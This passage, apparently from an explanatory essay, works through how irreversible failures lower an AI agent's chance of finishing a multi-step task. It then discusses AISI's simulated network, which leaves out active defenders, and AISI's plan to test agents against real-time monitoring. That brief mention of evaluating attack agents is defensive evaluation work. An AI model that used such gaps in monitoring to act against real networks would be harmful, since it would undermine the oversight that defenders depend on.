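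Irreversible actions cause further trouble. Suppose a task has 32 steps, an agent gets each step right half the time, and it always sees at once whether a step worked. If it can try again freely, it will finish after about 64 tries. Now suppose that one failed try in 20 ruins the whole task. The agent then gets through each step with probability

0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.95) = 95.2%

and finishes all 32 steps only 21% of the time. The check is exactly as accurate as before, but the agent can no longer use it safely. If somebody can reset the task, the agent needs about five runs on average. If nobody can, a perfect verdict at the end only confirms the failure.

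Programmers can undo most changes to code, and AISI can reset its simulated network, but nobody can unsend an email or undo a physical experiment. Before an irreversible action, the loop has to check the plan instead of the result, and this check is a prediction that may be wrong.

A simulation lets an agent fail safely, as long as the simulation resembles the real task closely enough. The rules of Go are a perfect simulation of Go, which is why AlphaGo Zero could look ahead without risk. AISI's simulation leaves out the defenders who might make a mistake irreversible in a real network. AISI plans to test agents on networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which should show how much the agents' success depended on failing without consequences.
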